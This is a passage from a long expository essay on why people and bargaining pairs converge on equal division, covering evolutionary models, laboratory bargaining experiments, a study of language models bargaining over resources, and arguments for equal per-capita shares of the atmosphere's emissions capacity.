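They got a faster result by having players bargain only with their neighbours. They placed 10,000 players on a square grid, where each dealt with the eight surrounding players and then copied the most successful of them. Equal division took over in more than 99 per cent of trials, after about 16 generations on average. In the three-demand game, a player inside a cluster of people demanding half earns 8 × 1/2 = 4 in each generation. A greedy player at the edge gets nothing from the three neighbours who demand half, so even if the other five are modest, the player earns at most 5 × 2/3, or about 3.3. Players at the edge therefore keep copying the equal demand, and the cluster spreads.

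### When players differ or choose whom to meet

These models assume that all the players are interchangeable. If players can tell landlords from tenants, a population can settle on a custom in which every landlord demands two thirds and every tenant demands one third. Like any exact division, this is an equilibrium, and it wastes nothing because the demands are compatible. An equal division would be no more efficient, so the pressure that favoured equality in the simpler model disappears.

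Young's own model, in *An evolutionary model of bargaining* (1993), offers a reply because it has two distinct populations. Its players look at a sample of past bargains, choose the best response to them and occasionally make mistakes. In the long run they tend towards a version of Nash's solution that can give the two sides different weights. If the sides have the same attitude to risk and see the same number of past bargains, they split equally. A side that sees more of them tends to do better, because a few unusual demands are less likely to persuade it to give way. The reply therefore supports equal division only between parties in similar positions, and only over a very long time.

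The outcome also depends on who meets whom. Suppose that a fraction *r* of a person's meetings are with people who make the same demand and the rest are random. In the three-demand game, a newcomer who demands half then averages 1/4 + *r*/2 in the trap, compared with one third for everyone else, so equal demands can spread if *r* is above one sixth. But greedy players do best when they avoid each other and find modest partners. If they can do this, the unequal mixture becomes harder to escape.

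In 1998, Justin D'Arms and colleagues presented a model that they thought undermined Skyrms's account. *Evolutionary explanations of distributive justice* (2000) replies with a model in which players have fixed locations. Alexander and Skyrms had also tested whether the result depended on having neighbours or on the copying rule. Equal division won more than 99 per cent of trials with fixed neighbours under either of two copying rules, compared with 68 to 70 per cent with randomly chosen partners. This supports the account for communities in which people deal repeatedly with those around them. The model fits a few states negotiating one treaty much less well, because they differ visibly from each other and have few earlier bargains to copy.

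### Justice as an endorsed convention

Everyone in a population might demand half even if they all cared only about money. O'Connor (2019), in *Methods, Models, and the Evolution of Moral Psychology*, notes that evolutionary models explain behaviour, but that explaining the psychology behind it takes a further step. One possible step is internalisation, in which people come to believe they should follow a rule even if no one would punish them for breaking it. People also tend to regard some of their rules as binding on everyone, including people in other cultures.

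If this happens to a rule for dividing things, the focal-point and entitlement explanations describe two stages of one process. A division catches on because it helps people agree. People who grow up with it then come to believe they owe it to each other, and may keep to it even when they don't need to agree. Skyrms's models give a reason why that division would often be equal, but people could also come to believe they owe each other an unequal division, such as a southern tenant's two thirds.

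The evidence for the last stage is thin. The Michigan students adopted a group's division as their idea of fairness, but most did not think they had to act on it. Asking whether the rule could be changed by agreement would reveal more. O'Connor cites a study in which Amish schoolchildren said that working on Sunday would be acceptable if God allowed it, but most denied this about stealing. People who think of equal shares as these children thought of the ban on stealing see them as more than a convention, however they came to that belief. O'Connor also reports that economists disagree about how much of people's concern for equality is due to social norms, though most seem to accept that some aversion to inequality is innate.

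A moral realist, who thinks that some moral claims are true whatever people believe, can accept this whole history. Most people learn 7 × 8 = 56 by rote and would have learned 54 if their teachers had taught them that, but this doesn't affect which answer is correct. Similarly, the usefulness of equal division in bargaining might explain why people believe it is fair without settling whether they are right.

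The comparison is weaker than it first seems, because people can check multiplication by counting. If custom would have produced the same belief about fairness whether or not it was true, then the belief's being widespread is poor evidence for it, and the realist needs a different argument. Alexander and Skyrms state two principles that would supply one. If two people are in symmetrical positions, their shares should not change when they swap places, and a division is unjust if another would make both of them better off. Together these require an equal split of a windfall. Someone can still reject the principles, but the convenience of equal splits doesn't refute them.

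The realist can also say that a custom is unjust even when everyone endorses it. Someone who thinks justice is only an endorsed convention can criticise a custom only by appealing to another convention, and there may not be one. But a realist can still give conventions moral weight. If a tenant has bought machinery, reasonably expecting to receive two thirds of the crop, a landlord who suddenly insists on half may wrong the tenant, even though nothing made two thirds the right share before the custom existed.

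## Bargaining experiments in which equality is costly or only approximate

In the demand game, an equal division uses up the whole total, so players can agree on it without wasting anything. In other negotiations, people may have to give something up to get equality, or the things they are dividing may not split into equal halves. Experiments on such cases show how much people will give up for an equal division, and whether some arbitrary feature of the situation can serve as a focal point instead.

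### The bargaining table

*Focal points in tacit bargaining problems* (Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues, 2013) introduced a game for testing whether arbitrary features influence bargaining. Two players see a nine-by-nine grid on which each has a square, called a base. Discs with money values lie on the grid, and each player claims as many as they like. If both claim the same disc, neither earns anything. Otherwise, each gets the total value of the discs they claimed. A disc's position doesn't affect its value, but players can use it to coordinate by each claiming the discs on their own side.

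In this first version, players made their claims without communicating. They were much more likely to claim discs on their own side, even when this favoured one of them. One could object that nearness isn't arbitrary, because in daily life people often find it easier to take what is close to them. The researchers later replied that Schelling's theory is about such associations, since a focal point has to come to mind somehow, and that the test is fair as long as players know that a disc's position doesn't change what anybody earns.

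### When players want different outcomes

Position works much less well when the players disagree about which outcome is best. Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues (2019), in *Focal points and payoff information in tacit bargaining*, had 118 students make claims in thirty situations without communication or feedback. Each situation had two discs, and in the cases below each player was nearer to a different one. In some cases both discs were worth £10 to both players. In others, each player had one disc worth £10 and one worth £11, and the researchers varied what the players knew about which disc was worth more. The last column gives the chance, based on the students' claims, that a random pair would take one disc each.

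| Values of the discs | Students who claimed only the near disc | Chance of taking one disc each |
|---|---|---|
| Both £10 | 86% | 74% |
| £10 and £11; both players knew that the same disc was better for both | 77% if it was worth £10, 62% if it was worth £11 | 54% |
| £10 and £11; players knew only their own values | 48% if it was worth £10, 81% if it was worth £11 | 52% |
| £10 and £11; neither player knew which was which | 75% | 59% |

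When two £10 discs lay midway between the bases, the chance was only 47 per cent, so position helped a great deal. It helped much less when both players wanted the same £11 disc, where moving the discs from the middle to the players' own sides raised the chance only from 43 to 54 per cent.

Vincent Crawford, Uri Gneezy and Yuval Rottenstreich had found an even stronger effect in *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited* (2008). Their players earned money if they chose the same label. According to Isoni and colleagues, players often matched on a prominent label when their interests agreed, but in some games a payoff difference of only two per cent made them match less often than if they had chosen at random.

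Crawford and his colleagues explain this by supposing that people reason only a few steps ahead. A player first imagines an opponent who tends to choose whatever pays that opponent more. If the payoffs are close, the best reply is to give way. A player who thinks one step further expects the other to give way, and so insists. A pair succeeds only if one player insists and the other gives way. If 70 per cent of people give way, a random pair succeeds with probability 2 × 0.7 × 0.3, or 42 per cent, and no proportion of people giving way can raise that chance above 50 per cent. In this theory, labels only break ties, so they stop mattering once payoffs differ at all.

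That is too strong a claim for the bargaining table, where position still had some effect. But many students do seem to have given way. With the discs midway between the bases, 54 per cent claimed the £10 disc and 40 per cent the £11 disc. Students were also less likely to claim the near disc when it was the better one. Isoni and Sugden (2025), in *Novel evidence of team reasoning in spatially-framed experimental bargaining games*, likewise found that some players favoured by position did not take the advantage.

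The 2019 researchers had expected position to help players coordinate more when they couldn't see that their interests conflicted, but the results didn't support this. Students who knew only their own values could have ignored them and taken the near disc, which always works if the other player does the same. But many chose the disc worth more to them. Even students who didn't know which disc was better would have agreed less often than students with two £10 discs. States dividing a cap nearly always prefer different outcomes, so a formula that everybody notices may still fail if it has no other advantage.

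### Ninety seconds of bargaining

In *Efficiency, Equality, and Labeling*, Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues (2014) let 312 students communicate by claiming discs and withdrawing their claims for 90 seconds, while watching what the other player did. A deal became binding once both players accepted it. Players could also leave discs unclaimed, and in some games they had to give up money to get an equal split. With discs worth £5, £1 and £5, for example, they could get £5 each only by leaving the £1 disc unclaimed. The ranges in the table cover different layouts of the same discs.

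| Discs | Cost of an equal division | Pairs that divided equally | Pairs that took everything and divided it as equally as possible | Pairs that earned nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £5, £5 | None | 99–100% | 99–100% | 0–1% |
| £5, £1, £5 | £1 | 7–10% | 87% | 2–4% |
| £4, £2, £4 | £2 | 13–16% | 76% | 8–11% |
| £4, £3, £4 | £3 | 6–7% | 75–79% | 11–18% |
| £5, £5, £5 | £5 | 6–11% | 76–82% | 8–18% |
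| £5, £6 | Not possible | – | 94–98% | 2–4% |
| £3, £8 | Not possible | – | 74–79% | 19–24% |

Players nearly always divided the money equally when this cost them nothing, but rarely did so when it meant leaving some unclaimed. With three £5 discs, more than three quarters of pairs agreed on a £10–£5 split. The player who got £5 would have received the same amount if each had taken one disc and left the third unclaimed. In Fehr and Schmidt's model, even the slightest aversion to being behind would make that player prefer the equal split.

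The layout of the discs did not override equality or efficiency. In games with £10 in small discs, one layout suggested a 4–6 division and another 3–7, but about 80 per cent of pairs chose 5–5 and none chose 3–7. In the game with a £1 disc, equal divisions were no more common when the layout put one £5 disc near each player and the £1 disc in the middle.

However, position helped players choose between divisions that were otherwise alike. When there was one £5 disc near each player, in 87 per cent of the pairs who took one disc each, each player took the nearer one. With a £5 and a £6 disc, about two thirds of deals gave the £6 disc to the player whose base was nearer to it. With a £3 and an £8 disc, only 55 per cent of deals gave the larger disc to the nearer player, a result that could be due to chance.

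Position mostly affected deals that players made in the first minute. When players had not settled by then, both typically claimed the larger share and waited for the other to back down. This timing doesn't fit well with Schelling's argument that bargaining becomes tacit just before a deadline, because people who foresee that should settle on the conspicuous division beforehand. The researchers think position mainly affected people who were reluctant to fight for more.

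The weak demand for equality may be partly due to the experiment's design. Both players had the same opportunity to claim every disc, and the researchers suggest that people mind an unequal result less when the procedure is fair. Students also played 18 games with changing partners, so a player who did badly in one game could hope to do better in another. Demand for equality was stronger when Dorothea Herreiner and Clemens Puppe had players divide objects that were worth different amounts to each of them. In one of their games, 19 of 48 pairs chose a division that gave one player 46 points and the other 75, while 22 pairs chose 45 points each, which meant both players gave up money to be equal.

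### How much a pair will lose to be equal

In *Efficiency Versus Equality in Bargaining*, Galeotti, Montero and Poulsen (2018) studied cases in which an equal division gave the poorer player more than the most equal division that used everything, which never happened at the bargaining table. Their 112 students had two minutes to agree on one of two or three contracts, and could exchange as many proposals and messages as they liked. In one set of games, the unequal contracts gave one player 120 points and the other 40, with 20 points worth £1. The researchers varied what the equal contract paid.

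| Equal payment to each player | Points the pair lost by choosing it | Equal deals when either player could get 120 | Equal deals when only one player could |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 0 | 95% | 93% |
| 70 | 20 | 83% | 91% |
| 60 | 40 | 79% | 64% |
| 50 | 60 | 46% | 32% |
| 40 | 80 | 4% | 5% |
| 30 | 100 | 7% | 0% |

Support for equality fell gradually as its cost rose to 60 points, then almost disappeared once the equal contract paid the poorer player no more than the unequal one. The size of the loss can't fully explain this, because when bargaining, fewer than one pair in ten would give up even £1 out of £11 to be equal. A better explanation is that equality depends on someone gaining money by insisting on it. The poorer player was still 10 points better off under the equal contract when it paid 50 points each, but neither player was better off when it paid 40.

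Another result is hard to explain by inequality aversion. The researchers kept the equal contract at 50 points each and the poorer player's payment at 40, and raised the richer player's payment from 70 to 120 and then to 240. The gap in the unequal contract grew from 30 points to 200, but equal deals became less common. When either player could get the larger payment, the share of equal deals fell from 71 to 46 to 36 per cent. When only one could, 61 per cent of pairs agreed on 240 and 40. In Fehr and Schmidt's model, a poorer player with *α* above one fifth would prefer no deal to this one. Some of those who accepted may have thought it mean to deny the other player 190 points to gain 10 themselves.

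Some players who agreed to unequal payments still preserved a form of equality by giving each other an equal chance of the larger payment. When either player could get the larger payment, nearly half of the unequal deals followed a game of rock-paper-scissors, which the players arranged in the chat and whose result they almost always honoured. Someone who thinks both players matter equally could accept this, as in Stark's example of a lottery with equal chances.

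Over all the games, 40 per cent of pairs also chose the equal contract when each player had an unequal contract in their favour, compared with 35 per cent when only one did. One of the assumptions behind Nash's theory, the independence of irrelevant alternatives, rules this out. If a pair would settle on 50–50 when 40–120 and 120–40 are also available, removing 120–40 should not make them abandon it. The difference is small, and it went the other way in the games with 70 points each. But it makes sense if people use equality partly to end a dispute. If they chose it because they owed each other equal shares, the number of unequal contracts available shouldn't matter.

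### Equal requests by language models

AI language models also make equal requests when other divisions would earn more. In *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard*, Yao, Zou and Hawkins (2026) had pairs of models bargain over shared supplies of resources such as wood and stone. Each model earned points by completing its own projects, which required particular mixes of resources. Neither was initially told about the other's projects. Each could send up to five messages before they submitted their purchase requests, and neither earned anything if their combined requests exceeded the supply.

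The two models requested identical amounts of a resource in 12.5 per cent of 2,880 rounds. The pair fell short of the best joint result in almost half of these rounds. The rate across all rounds was about 48 per cent, so identical requests were not obviously worse than usual.

There is better evidence that the equal requests were a shortcut. The researchers gave one pairing, GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash, full descriptions of both sets of projects. Equal requests that came with a worse joint result then fell from 5.0 to 1.7 per cent of rounds, although the pairing didn't reach the best joint result any more often. Equal division seems to have been partly a substitute for finding out what each side needed.

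This is weak evidence about moral belief. A person who holds the presumption of equality would also give up equal shares on learning that needs differ, so the drop doesn't count against that view. An equal request also doesn't show that a model has any view of what is owed, since the model may only be reproducing a common pattern in human writing. The amounts were equal only as quantities of wood or stone, and the same quantity could be worth far more to one side than to the other. The study did not test the strongest models available.

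### Exact and nearly equal divisions

If people care about equality for its own sake, a nearly equal division should be almost as attractive as an exactly equal one. As a focal point it may be much less attractive, because only one split is exactly 50–50 and many are close to it. Werner Güth, Steffen Huck and Wieland Müller tested this in *The Relevance of Equal Splits in Ultimatum Games* (2001) by giving proposers a choice between a very unequal offer and a fair one, which was exactly equal in some games and only nearly equal in others. Proposers chose the fair offer less often when it was only nearly equal.

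Inequality aversion doesn't predict this. Suppose a proposer can keep either 85 or 50 of 100 dollars and expects the other player to accept either offer. In Fehr and Schmidt's model, only someone with *β* above one half keeps 50. If the fair offer leaves the proposer 51 rather than 50, the condition is 51 − 2*β* > 85 − 70*β*, which gives the same threshold. The same people should choose the fair offer in both cases. The chance that the other player rejects the unequal offer shouldn't change either, because in this model it depends only on the two payoffs in that offer.

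A belief that people are owed equal shares doesn't easily explain the result either, since 51–49 is much closer to equal than 85–15. But some people may feel less bound by a rule of equal division when they can't follow it exactly, which would produce the same pattern.

The 2019 paper by Isoni and colleagues describes a related experiment by Faillo and colleagues (2017), in which two players had to choose the same option from three without talking. When the options paid 10–9, 9–10 and 9–9, 69 per cent of players chose 9–9. When the third option paid 9–8 instead, only 5.6 per cent chose it. Because 9–8 also pays one player less, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of exact equality. But choosing 9–9 over 10–9 gives up one unit and makes nobody better off. Most players did this when they could not talk, whereas fewer than one pair in ten made the similar sacrifice of leaving the £1 disc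 unclaimed when they could communicate. The experiments differ in other ways, but the contrast suggests that people valued equality more as a way to coordinate than for its own sake.

Among players with equal power and no earned claims, equality is a very strong focal point when it is exact and costs nothing. It keeps much of its strength at a moderate cost if one party would do worse under the alternative. It loses most of that strength when the parties can talk and find a division that gives one of them more and neither less. A negotiator who adjusts equal shares slightly to win over a reluctant party therefore risks inviting further demands, even if the new shares are almost as fair.

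## Bargaining experiments in which one side has a stronger claim or more power

Negotiators often have claims based on earlier agreements or on what they have contributed. Gächter and Riedl (2005), in *Moral Property Rights in Bargaining with Infeasible Claims*, studied what happens when there is no longer enough money to satisfy such claims. They found that the claims influenced the players' opening offers, how long they bargained, what they conceded and whether they agreed. According to Bolton and Karagözoğlu, most of the settlements were compromises between the divisions the two sides could argue for.

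Bolton and Karagözoğlu used a similar design with 172 students. Each pair played the heads of two departments in a firm, and a general-knowledge quiz determined which of them was the high performer. In the past, the firm had given the high performer 3,360 points and the other 1,120, a 75–25 division. Now there was less to share, usually 2,420 points. Keeping the old proportions would give them 1,815 and 605, while an equal split would give them 1,210 each. Before bargaining, the students privately wrote down what they thought a neutral arbitrator would call fair.

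In one version, pairs had ten minutes to exchange offers and messages, and got nothing if they failed to agree. In another, the high performer could also stop bargaining at any time and make a final offer, which the low performer could only accept or reject. A third version had only the final offer.

| Average percentage for the high performer | Free bargaining | Free bargaining with an optional final offer | Final offer only |
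|---|---|---|---|
| High performers' idea of fair | 65 | 66 | 67 |
| Low performers' idea of fair | 56 | 59 | 57 |
| High performers' opening offer | 72 | 73 | – |
| Low performers' opening offer | 46 | 46 | – |
| Agreed division | 55 | 60 | 64 |

Most students in both roles thought the high performer should get more than half. But in free bargaining the high performers averaged 55 per cent, with agreements clustering at 50–50 and near 60–40. Low performers who made the first offer proposed giving the high performer 46 per cent on average, less than low performers generally thought fair. Many of them seem to have used equality as a bargaining position even though they didn't expect the arbitrator to choose it.

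Equal power may also have kept the agreements close to half, since either player could leave the other with nothing. When the high performers could make a final offer, they got better terms, although only three of the 29 made one. The low performers' counter-offers gave the high performers an average of 54 per cent instead of 45. But the extra power hardly changed what either side called fair.

The 75–25 claim rested more on precedent than on the quiz. High performers averaged 23.8 correct answers and low performers 18.0, so a division in proportion to correct answers would have given the high performers about 57 per cent. The students did not know the exact scores, but they knew that the firm had once paid three to one. In a 2006 experiment, Gächter and Riedl varied the past division and found that settlements shifted with it, which shouldn't happen if a better quiz score alone created the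 entitlement. As with the farm leases in Illinois, what people thought they were owed seems to have depended partly on custom. The experiments can't show whether players felt bound by the precedent or just found it a convenient point on which to agree.

### When one person decides alone

In the dictator game, one player divides the money and the other has to accept the result. The first player doesn't need the other's agreement or have to guess what the other will claim, so a selfish player has no reason to give anything away. An equal split in this game is therefore better evidence of a moral motive than an equal split reached by bargaining.

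In *The Pluralism of Fairness Ideals* (2007), Cappelen, Hole and colleagues used this game to find out how many people favour equal shares when contributions differ. They gave 96 students at a Norwegian business school 300 kroner each, about $50, to keep or invest. A random draw determined whether a student's investments would double or quadruple. The researchers then paired the students, and each proposed how to divide the pair's joint income, knowing that a random draw would decide whose proposal counted.

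Suppose A invests 200 kroner and gets back 800, while B invests 100 and gets back 200. The researchers distinguished three views of how to divide the 1,000 kroner:

- A strict egalitarian thinks each should get 500.
- A libertarian thinks people should keep what they produce, so A should get 800.
- A liberal egalitarian holds people responsible for their choices but not for their luck. This means dividing the total in proportion to investments, which gives A 667.

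The students also wanted money for themselves, so their offers did not directly reveal their views of what was fair. In the researchers' model, a person who considers *m* their own fair share of a total *X* keeps *m* + (*γ*/*β*)*X*, where *γ* and *β* are the weights the person gives to money and fairness. (This *β* differs from the one in Fehr and Schmidt's model.) With typical weights, someone who thinks half of 1,000 kroner is fair offers about 350. The researchers used the way offers changed with investments and returns to estimate that 43.5 per cent of the students were strict egalitarians, 38.1 per cent liberal egalitarians and 18.4 per cent libertarians.

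So more than half of the students thought that contributions should count, though a large minority held to strict equality. The estimated share of strict egalitarians has a standard error of nine percentage points, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from a quarter to three fifths. These figures also describe what students thought was fair, and many did not act on it. Only 27 per cent of offers were exactly half, even counting those in pairs with identical investments and returns, where an equal split is fair on all three views. Another 31 per cent left the other player with nothing.

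Students showed little sign of picking whichever view of fairness suited them. When investments or returns differed, a student who chose the most profitable view could have justified keeping 59 per cent on average instead of 50. Students asked for 73 per cent in these cases and 71 per cent when everything was the same, a difference that could be due to chance. But in the quiz experiment, each side's idea of fairness favoured that side. People may have less need for a convenient principle when they can take the money without persuading anyone.

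Other populations may divide differently among the three views. In *Fairness Across the World*, Almås, Cappelen and colleagues (2025) found that the meritocratic view is most common in Western countries, but egalitarian and libertarian views have substantial support in many places. So negotiators from different countries can't assume they agree on when contributions justify unequal shares.

### Looking fair and being fair

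People may give half because they want to look fair. Cappelen and colleagues reduced this motive by having a separate office pay the students by code number, so that neither the researchers nor the other students could tell what anyone earned.

James Andreoni and Douglas Bernheim examined the motive for equal division directly in *Social Image and the 50–50 Norm* (2009), by comparing choices that others could attribute to the giver with choices that might be due to luck. Suppose that chance replaces the giver's decision with a gift of nothing half of the time, and that 30 per cent of givers would choose to give nothing anyway. If a recipient gets nothing, the probability that chance was the cause is then 0.5/0.65, or 77 per cent. Givers who care only about appearances can therefore keep everything with little harm to their reputation, while those who think the other person is owed half have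 the same reason to give it as before.

Anbarci and Feltovich (2017), in *How fully do people exploit their bargaining position?*, summarise the finding that people kept closer to 50–50 when others could attribute an unequal split to them rather than to luck. Some people therefore gave half because they cared how they looked to others. Those who still gave half when they could hide may have believed they owed it, though some may have acted from habit or to think well of themselves. Even a concern for appearance depends on a moral standard, because giving half makes a person look fair only if others think half is fair.

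People who decide alone are also drawn to exact equality. Anbarci and Feltovich describe a 2014 experiment by Vittoria Levati and colleagues, in which dictators ranked possible divisions. Under most theories, people have a favourite division and like others less the further they are from it. When 50–50 was available, many more people broke this pattern. For instance, someone might rank keeping everything first, an equal split second, and every division in between lower. Neither selfishness nor ordinary inequality aversion explains such a ranking. The result suggests that people can follow exact equality as a rule of conduct even when they don't need anyone's agreement.

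Experiments can also separate moral concern from the need for agreement by including someone whose agreement isn't needed. In *Sharing with the Powerless Third* (Schwaninger, 2021), two people bargained over how to divide money among themselves and a third person who had no say. In most agreements, the third person got either nothing or exactly a third. When the third person got something, the two bargainers kept equal amounts in 94 per cent of cases. Bargainers hardly ever offered to give up money for the third person unless the other bargainer did the same.

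If the bargainers had thought everyone was owed an equal share, the third person's lack of power would have made no difference. Many did care about the third person, but they put equality with each other first. They need not have done so to find a focal point. Of the models Schwaninger compared, Fehr and Schmidt's model of inequality aversion fitted the agreements best. In that model, a bargainer who gives alone narrows the gap with the third person but falls behind the other bargainer, and the second effect matters more.

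### Weak responses to bargaining power

If people divide money equally only because neither has an advantage, they should stop doing so when one would get more than the other without a deal. Suppose A and B are dividing a total *T*, and without a deal A would get *a* and B would get *b*. Most theories of bargaining predict that each will get that amount plus half of what is left, so A's share is (*T* + *a* − *b*)/2. If the total is $100 and A can get $40 without a deal while B can get $10, A should get $65 and B $35. Each extra dollar A can get without a deal should raise A's share by 50 cents.

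Anbarci and Feltovich tested this in a demand game and in a game of free bargaining with a time limit. Players earned their no-deal payments by doing a repetitive task, because the researchers expected them to make more use of an advantage they had worked for. About a quarter of the time, one player's no-deal payment was more than half of the total.

Players in the demand game responded much less to these payments than the theories predict. When neither player could get more than half without a deal, players responded more in free bargaining than in the demand game, but still less than predicted. When one player could, responses were stronger in both games, but they roughly matched the prediction only in free bargaining. An equal split would then give that player less than having no deal, so it is no longer a safe compromise.

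Anbarci and Feltovich take no position on whether focal points or a preference for fairness caused the weak responses. The difference between the two games favours focal points, because players who can't exchange offers need an obvious division more. But the effect of a strong no-deal payment fits both explanations, because players who dislike inequality can also stay at 50–50 when their positions differ slightly and abandon it when they differ a lot. The predicted division is also equal in one respect, since both players gain the same amount over having no deal. Anbarci and Feltovich had expected players to turn to this kind of equality once 50–50 became too costly.

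Elizabeth Hoffman and Matthew Spitzer got a different result in 1982. One player in each pair could get about 80 per cent of the total without a deal, yet many pairs divided the money equally. The players bargained face to face and signed a joint record of their agreement, so some of those with the advantage may have accepted less to avoid looking greedy. Like the hidden-choice experiment, this suggests that equal division can depend on whether others can see a player's choice.

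### Committing to half

Chlaß and Miettinen (2025), in *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, gave some players a way to force concessions. In Jena, 288 students played 16 rounds, each time dividing 12 euros with a new partner. In the ordinary ultimatum game, one player, A, proposed a division and the other, B, stated the least B would accept, with neither seeing the other's decision. If they failed to agree, A got 2 euros and B got nothing. In a second version, B could announce a binding minimum before A made the offer. A selfish B should then demand 10 euros, leaving A with the same 2 euros as without a deal.

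Demands by players in B's position centred on 6 euros, half of the total, and none demanded 10, whereas seven players in A's position proposed keeping 10 or more at some point. In a third version, both players announced binding minimums at the same time. A had nothing to gain from announcing one, because A could wait, see B's minimum and claim the rest. Yet by the last rounds nearly all demands on both sides were 5 or 6 euros.

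Once experienced, players in B's position earned over 2 euros more per round in the versions with commitment than in the ordinary game. This did not reduce A's earnings, because pairs agreed more often. The estimated chance of a deal in the final rounds was 21 percentage points higher when only B could commit, and 26 points higher when both could.

Chlaß and Miettinen argue that inequality aversion alone doesn't explain these results. B in the second version had almost the same opportunity to exploit the other side as A had in the ordinary game, but used it much less. They also consider the possibility that people make mistakes, but make costly ones less often. Such mistakes can explain B's demands when only B could commit, but not why both sides settled on half when both could commit.

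They find two other explanations consistent with the whole pattern. One is reciprocity: a player who demands most of the money removes the other's chance of an equal outcome, and the other may retaliate. An experiment by Armin Falk and colleagues, which Anbarci and Feltovich describe, supports this explanation. Responders refused an 80–20 division much more often when the proposer could have offered half than when the proposer's only alternative was to take everything. The other explanation is that people want both sides to have similar freedom to choose, so they avoid commitments that would leave the other side with few options. Students who reasoned about morality in terms of equal rights were more likely to behave this way, but the experiment doesn't fully distinguish this explanation from reciprocity.

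It also doesn't rule out focal points. When both players can commit, they face something like the demand game, and two demands of 6 euros are an obvious way to make their claims compatible. This explanation is less direct when only B can commit, because A sees B's demand before making an offer. But B still has to guess what A will accept. A demand for 9 euros leaves A only 1 euro better off than refusing, and A might well take offense and refuse. Half is the most obvious demand that B can expect A to accept.

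The players could have split either the total or the gains from agreement equally. Because A would get 2 euros without a deal, an equal split of the gains would have given A 7 euros and B 5. Most players instead ignored A's small advantage and aimed for the simpler equal division of 6 each.

### When another claim displaces equality

A claim to more than half is most likely to prevail when the other side also regards it as legitimate. In a 1985 experiment described by Anbarci and Feltovich, Hoffman and Spitzer assigned the stronger bargaining position by chance to some players and by a game of skill to others. Players exploited their position only when they had earned it and the instructions made clear that exploiting it was acceptable, and the instructions had a larger effect than the game of skill.

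A known precedent can also make an unequal demand easier to accept. In the final-offer version of the department-head game, only two of 28 pairs failed to agree, even though the high performers averaged nearly two thirds of the money. Bolton and Karagözoğlu contrast this with an ultimatum experiment by John List and Todd Cherry, in which proposers had earned their role but had no 75–25 precedent. Responders refused between 31 and 44 per cent of demands for more than half. The precedent seems to have restrained proposers too, as only one of the 28 high performers asked for more than 75 per cent, compared with more than a quarter of List and Cherry's proposers. But precedent has limits, and in Gächter and Riedl's 2006 experiment a past division of 80–20 had less influence than one of 66–34.

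Even a claim that both sides recognise usually moves the agreement only part of the way from an equal split towards the claimed share. It moves the agreement further when the parties can bargain freely and the claimant would do better with no deal than with half. A state that asks for a large share of a cap because of its past use has a precedent much like the high performer's. If the other states accept that precedent as relevant, it may get more than an equal share. It can expect to get its full claim only if it has a good alternative to signing, in which case it needs the precedent less.

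## The claim that every person is entitled to an equal share of the atmosphere

The high performers in Bolton and Karagözoğlu's experiment could cite a quiz score and a past division to justify a larger share. Nobody can make a similar claim to have earned the atmosphere's capacity to absorb greenhouse gases, because it existed before anyone used it. If people are entitled to equal shares of anything, that capacity is one of the best candidates.

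The capacity is also limited. In *Just Emissions*, the political philosopher Simon Caney (2012) cites an estimate by Myles Allen and colleagues that humanity would have an even chance of keeping warming within 2°C if it emitted less than a trillion tonnes of carbon between 1750 and 2500. By 2009 it had emitted about half of that. The limit depends on how much warming and risk people will accept, but wherever it is set, each tonne that one country emits leaves less for the others.

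### From a common resource to equal shares

Anil Agarwal and Sunita Narain, of the Centre for Science and Environment in New Delhi, made an early case for dividing the Earth's capacity to absorb emissions among countries by population in *Global Warming in an Unequal World* (1991). They were responding to the World Resources Institute, an American research organisation, which had ranked Brazil, China and India among the five largest contributors to warming. Oceans, forests and soils remove part of what people emit, and the institute's method in effect credited each country with a share of this removal in proportion to its emissions. Agarwal and Narain objected that this gave the biggest polluters the largest share of something that belonged to everyone.

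The method of crediting states for natural removal can change which of them appear responsible. Suppose the world emits 100 units and nature removes 50. A rich state with 5 per cent of the world's people emits 30 units, and a poor state with 16 per cent emits 6. If removal is credited in proportion to emissions, the rich state gets a credit of 15 and the poor state gets 3, so both still add to the total in the atmosphere. If it is credited in proportion to population, the credits are 2.5 and 8. The rich state then adds 27.5 units, while the poor state emits less than its credit.

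The philosophical argument has the same structure. Emitting uses up a limited resource that nobody made, and nobody has a better claim to it than anyone else, so everyone should get the same amount. The last step relies on the presumption of equality, which Stark thinks nobody has adequately defended. Advocates of equal shares have therefore looked for a stronger justification.

Some environmental organisations claim that everyone shares a property right in the atmosphere, a view Moellendorf (2011) assesses in *Common atmospheric ownership and equal emissions entitlements*. Critics reply that the atmosphere may belong to nobody, but even then people wouldn't be free to use as much of it as they like. John Locke held that someone may take from unowned nature only if they leave "enough, and as good" for others, and left-libertarians read this as a limit of one equal share each. Robert Nozick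 read it more loosely, as a ban on making others worse off than they would have been if nobody had appropriated the resource. On this reading, a heavy emitter might be allowed more than an equal share if industrialisation had benefited everyone else enough. So Locke's condition supports equal shares only for those who already read it in an egalitarian way.

None of these arguments depends on a treaty. Hickey, in *Climate Change, Distributive Justice, and “Pre-Institutional” Limits on Resource Appropriation*, argues that individuals must keep their use of the atmosphere's absorptive capacity within a justifiable range, or fairly share the benefits of any excess, even before just institutions exist. On this view, the claim to a share is an entitlement in the full sense because it holds without any agreement.

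### Singer's two reasons

The philosopher Peter Singer defended equal per-capita shares in *One World* (2002) and summarised the procedure in a 2007 Project Syndicate column, *A Fair Deal on Climate Change*. The procedure is to estimate the total emissions that would keep warming within 2°C, divide that total by the world's population, and give each country one share per inhabitant. Countries that want more can buy from countries that need less. At the time of the column, the typical American caused about six times the emissions of the typical Chinese and up to 18 times those of the average Indian. China's emissions per person have since passed the world average, so China would now need to buy emissions rights too.

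Singer asks why anyone should have a greater entitlement to the atmosphere than others, which sounds like a claim about what people are owed. But in *One World* he also recommends the equal-share rule for "its simplicity, hence its suitability as a political compromise", and because he expects it to increase global welfare. As a utilitarian, he accepts that someone who knew all the consequences would not usually choose equal shares. He thinks equal shares are a good way to end a dispute when there is no other clear criterion, which is almost exactly what Schelling says about focal points.

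Singer, the best-known advocate of equal shares, supports them partly because he expects others to accept them. His support is therefore poor evidence that philosophers regard equal shares as a basic right, though his motives don't weaken the argument from the common resource.

### Past emissions

Someone who thinks every person is owed an equal share must also choose the date from which emissions count. Suppose two countries with equal populations share an emissions budget of 100 units, of which the first has already used 45 and the second 5. If they divide only the remaining 50 equally, they end up with 70 and 30. For each to end up with 50, the first can use only 5 more and the second 45.

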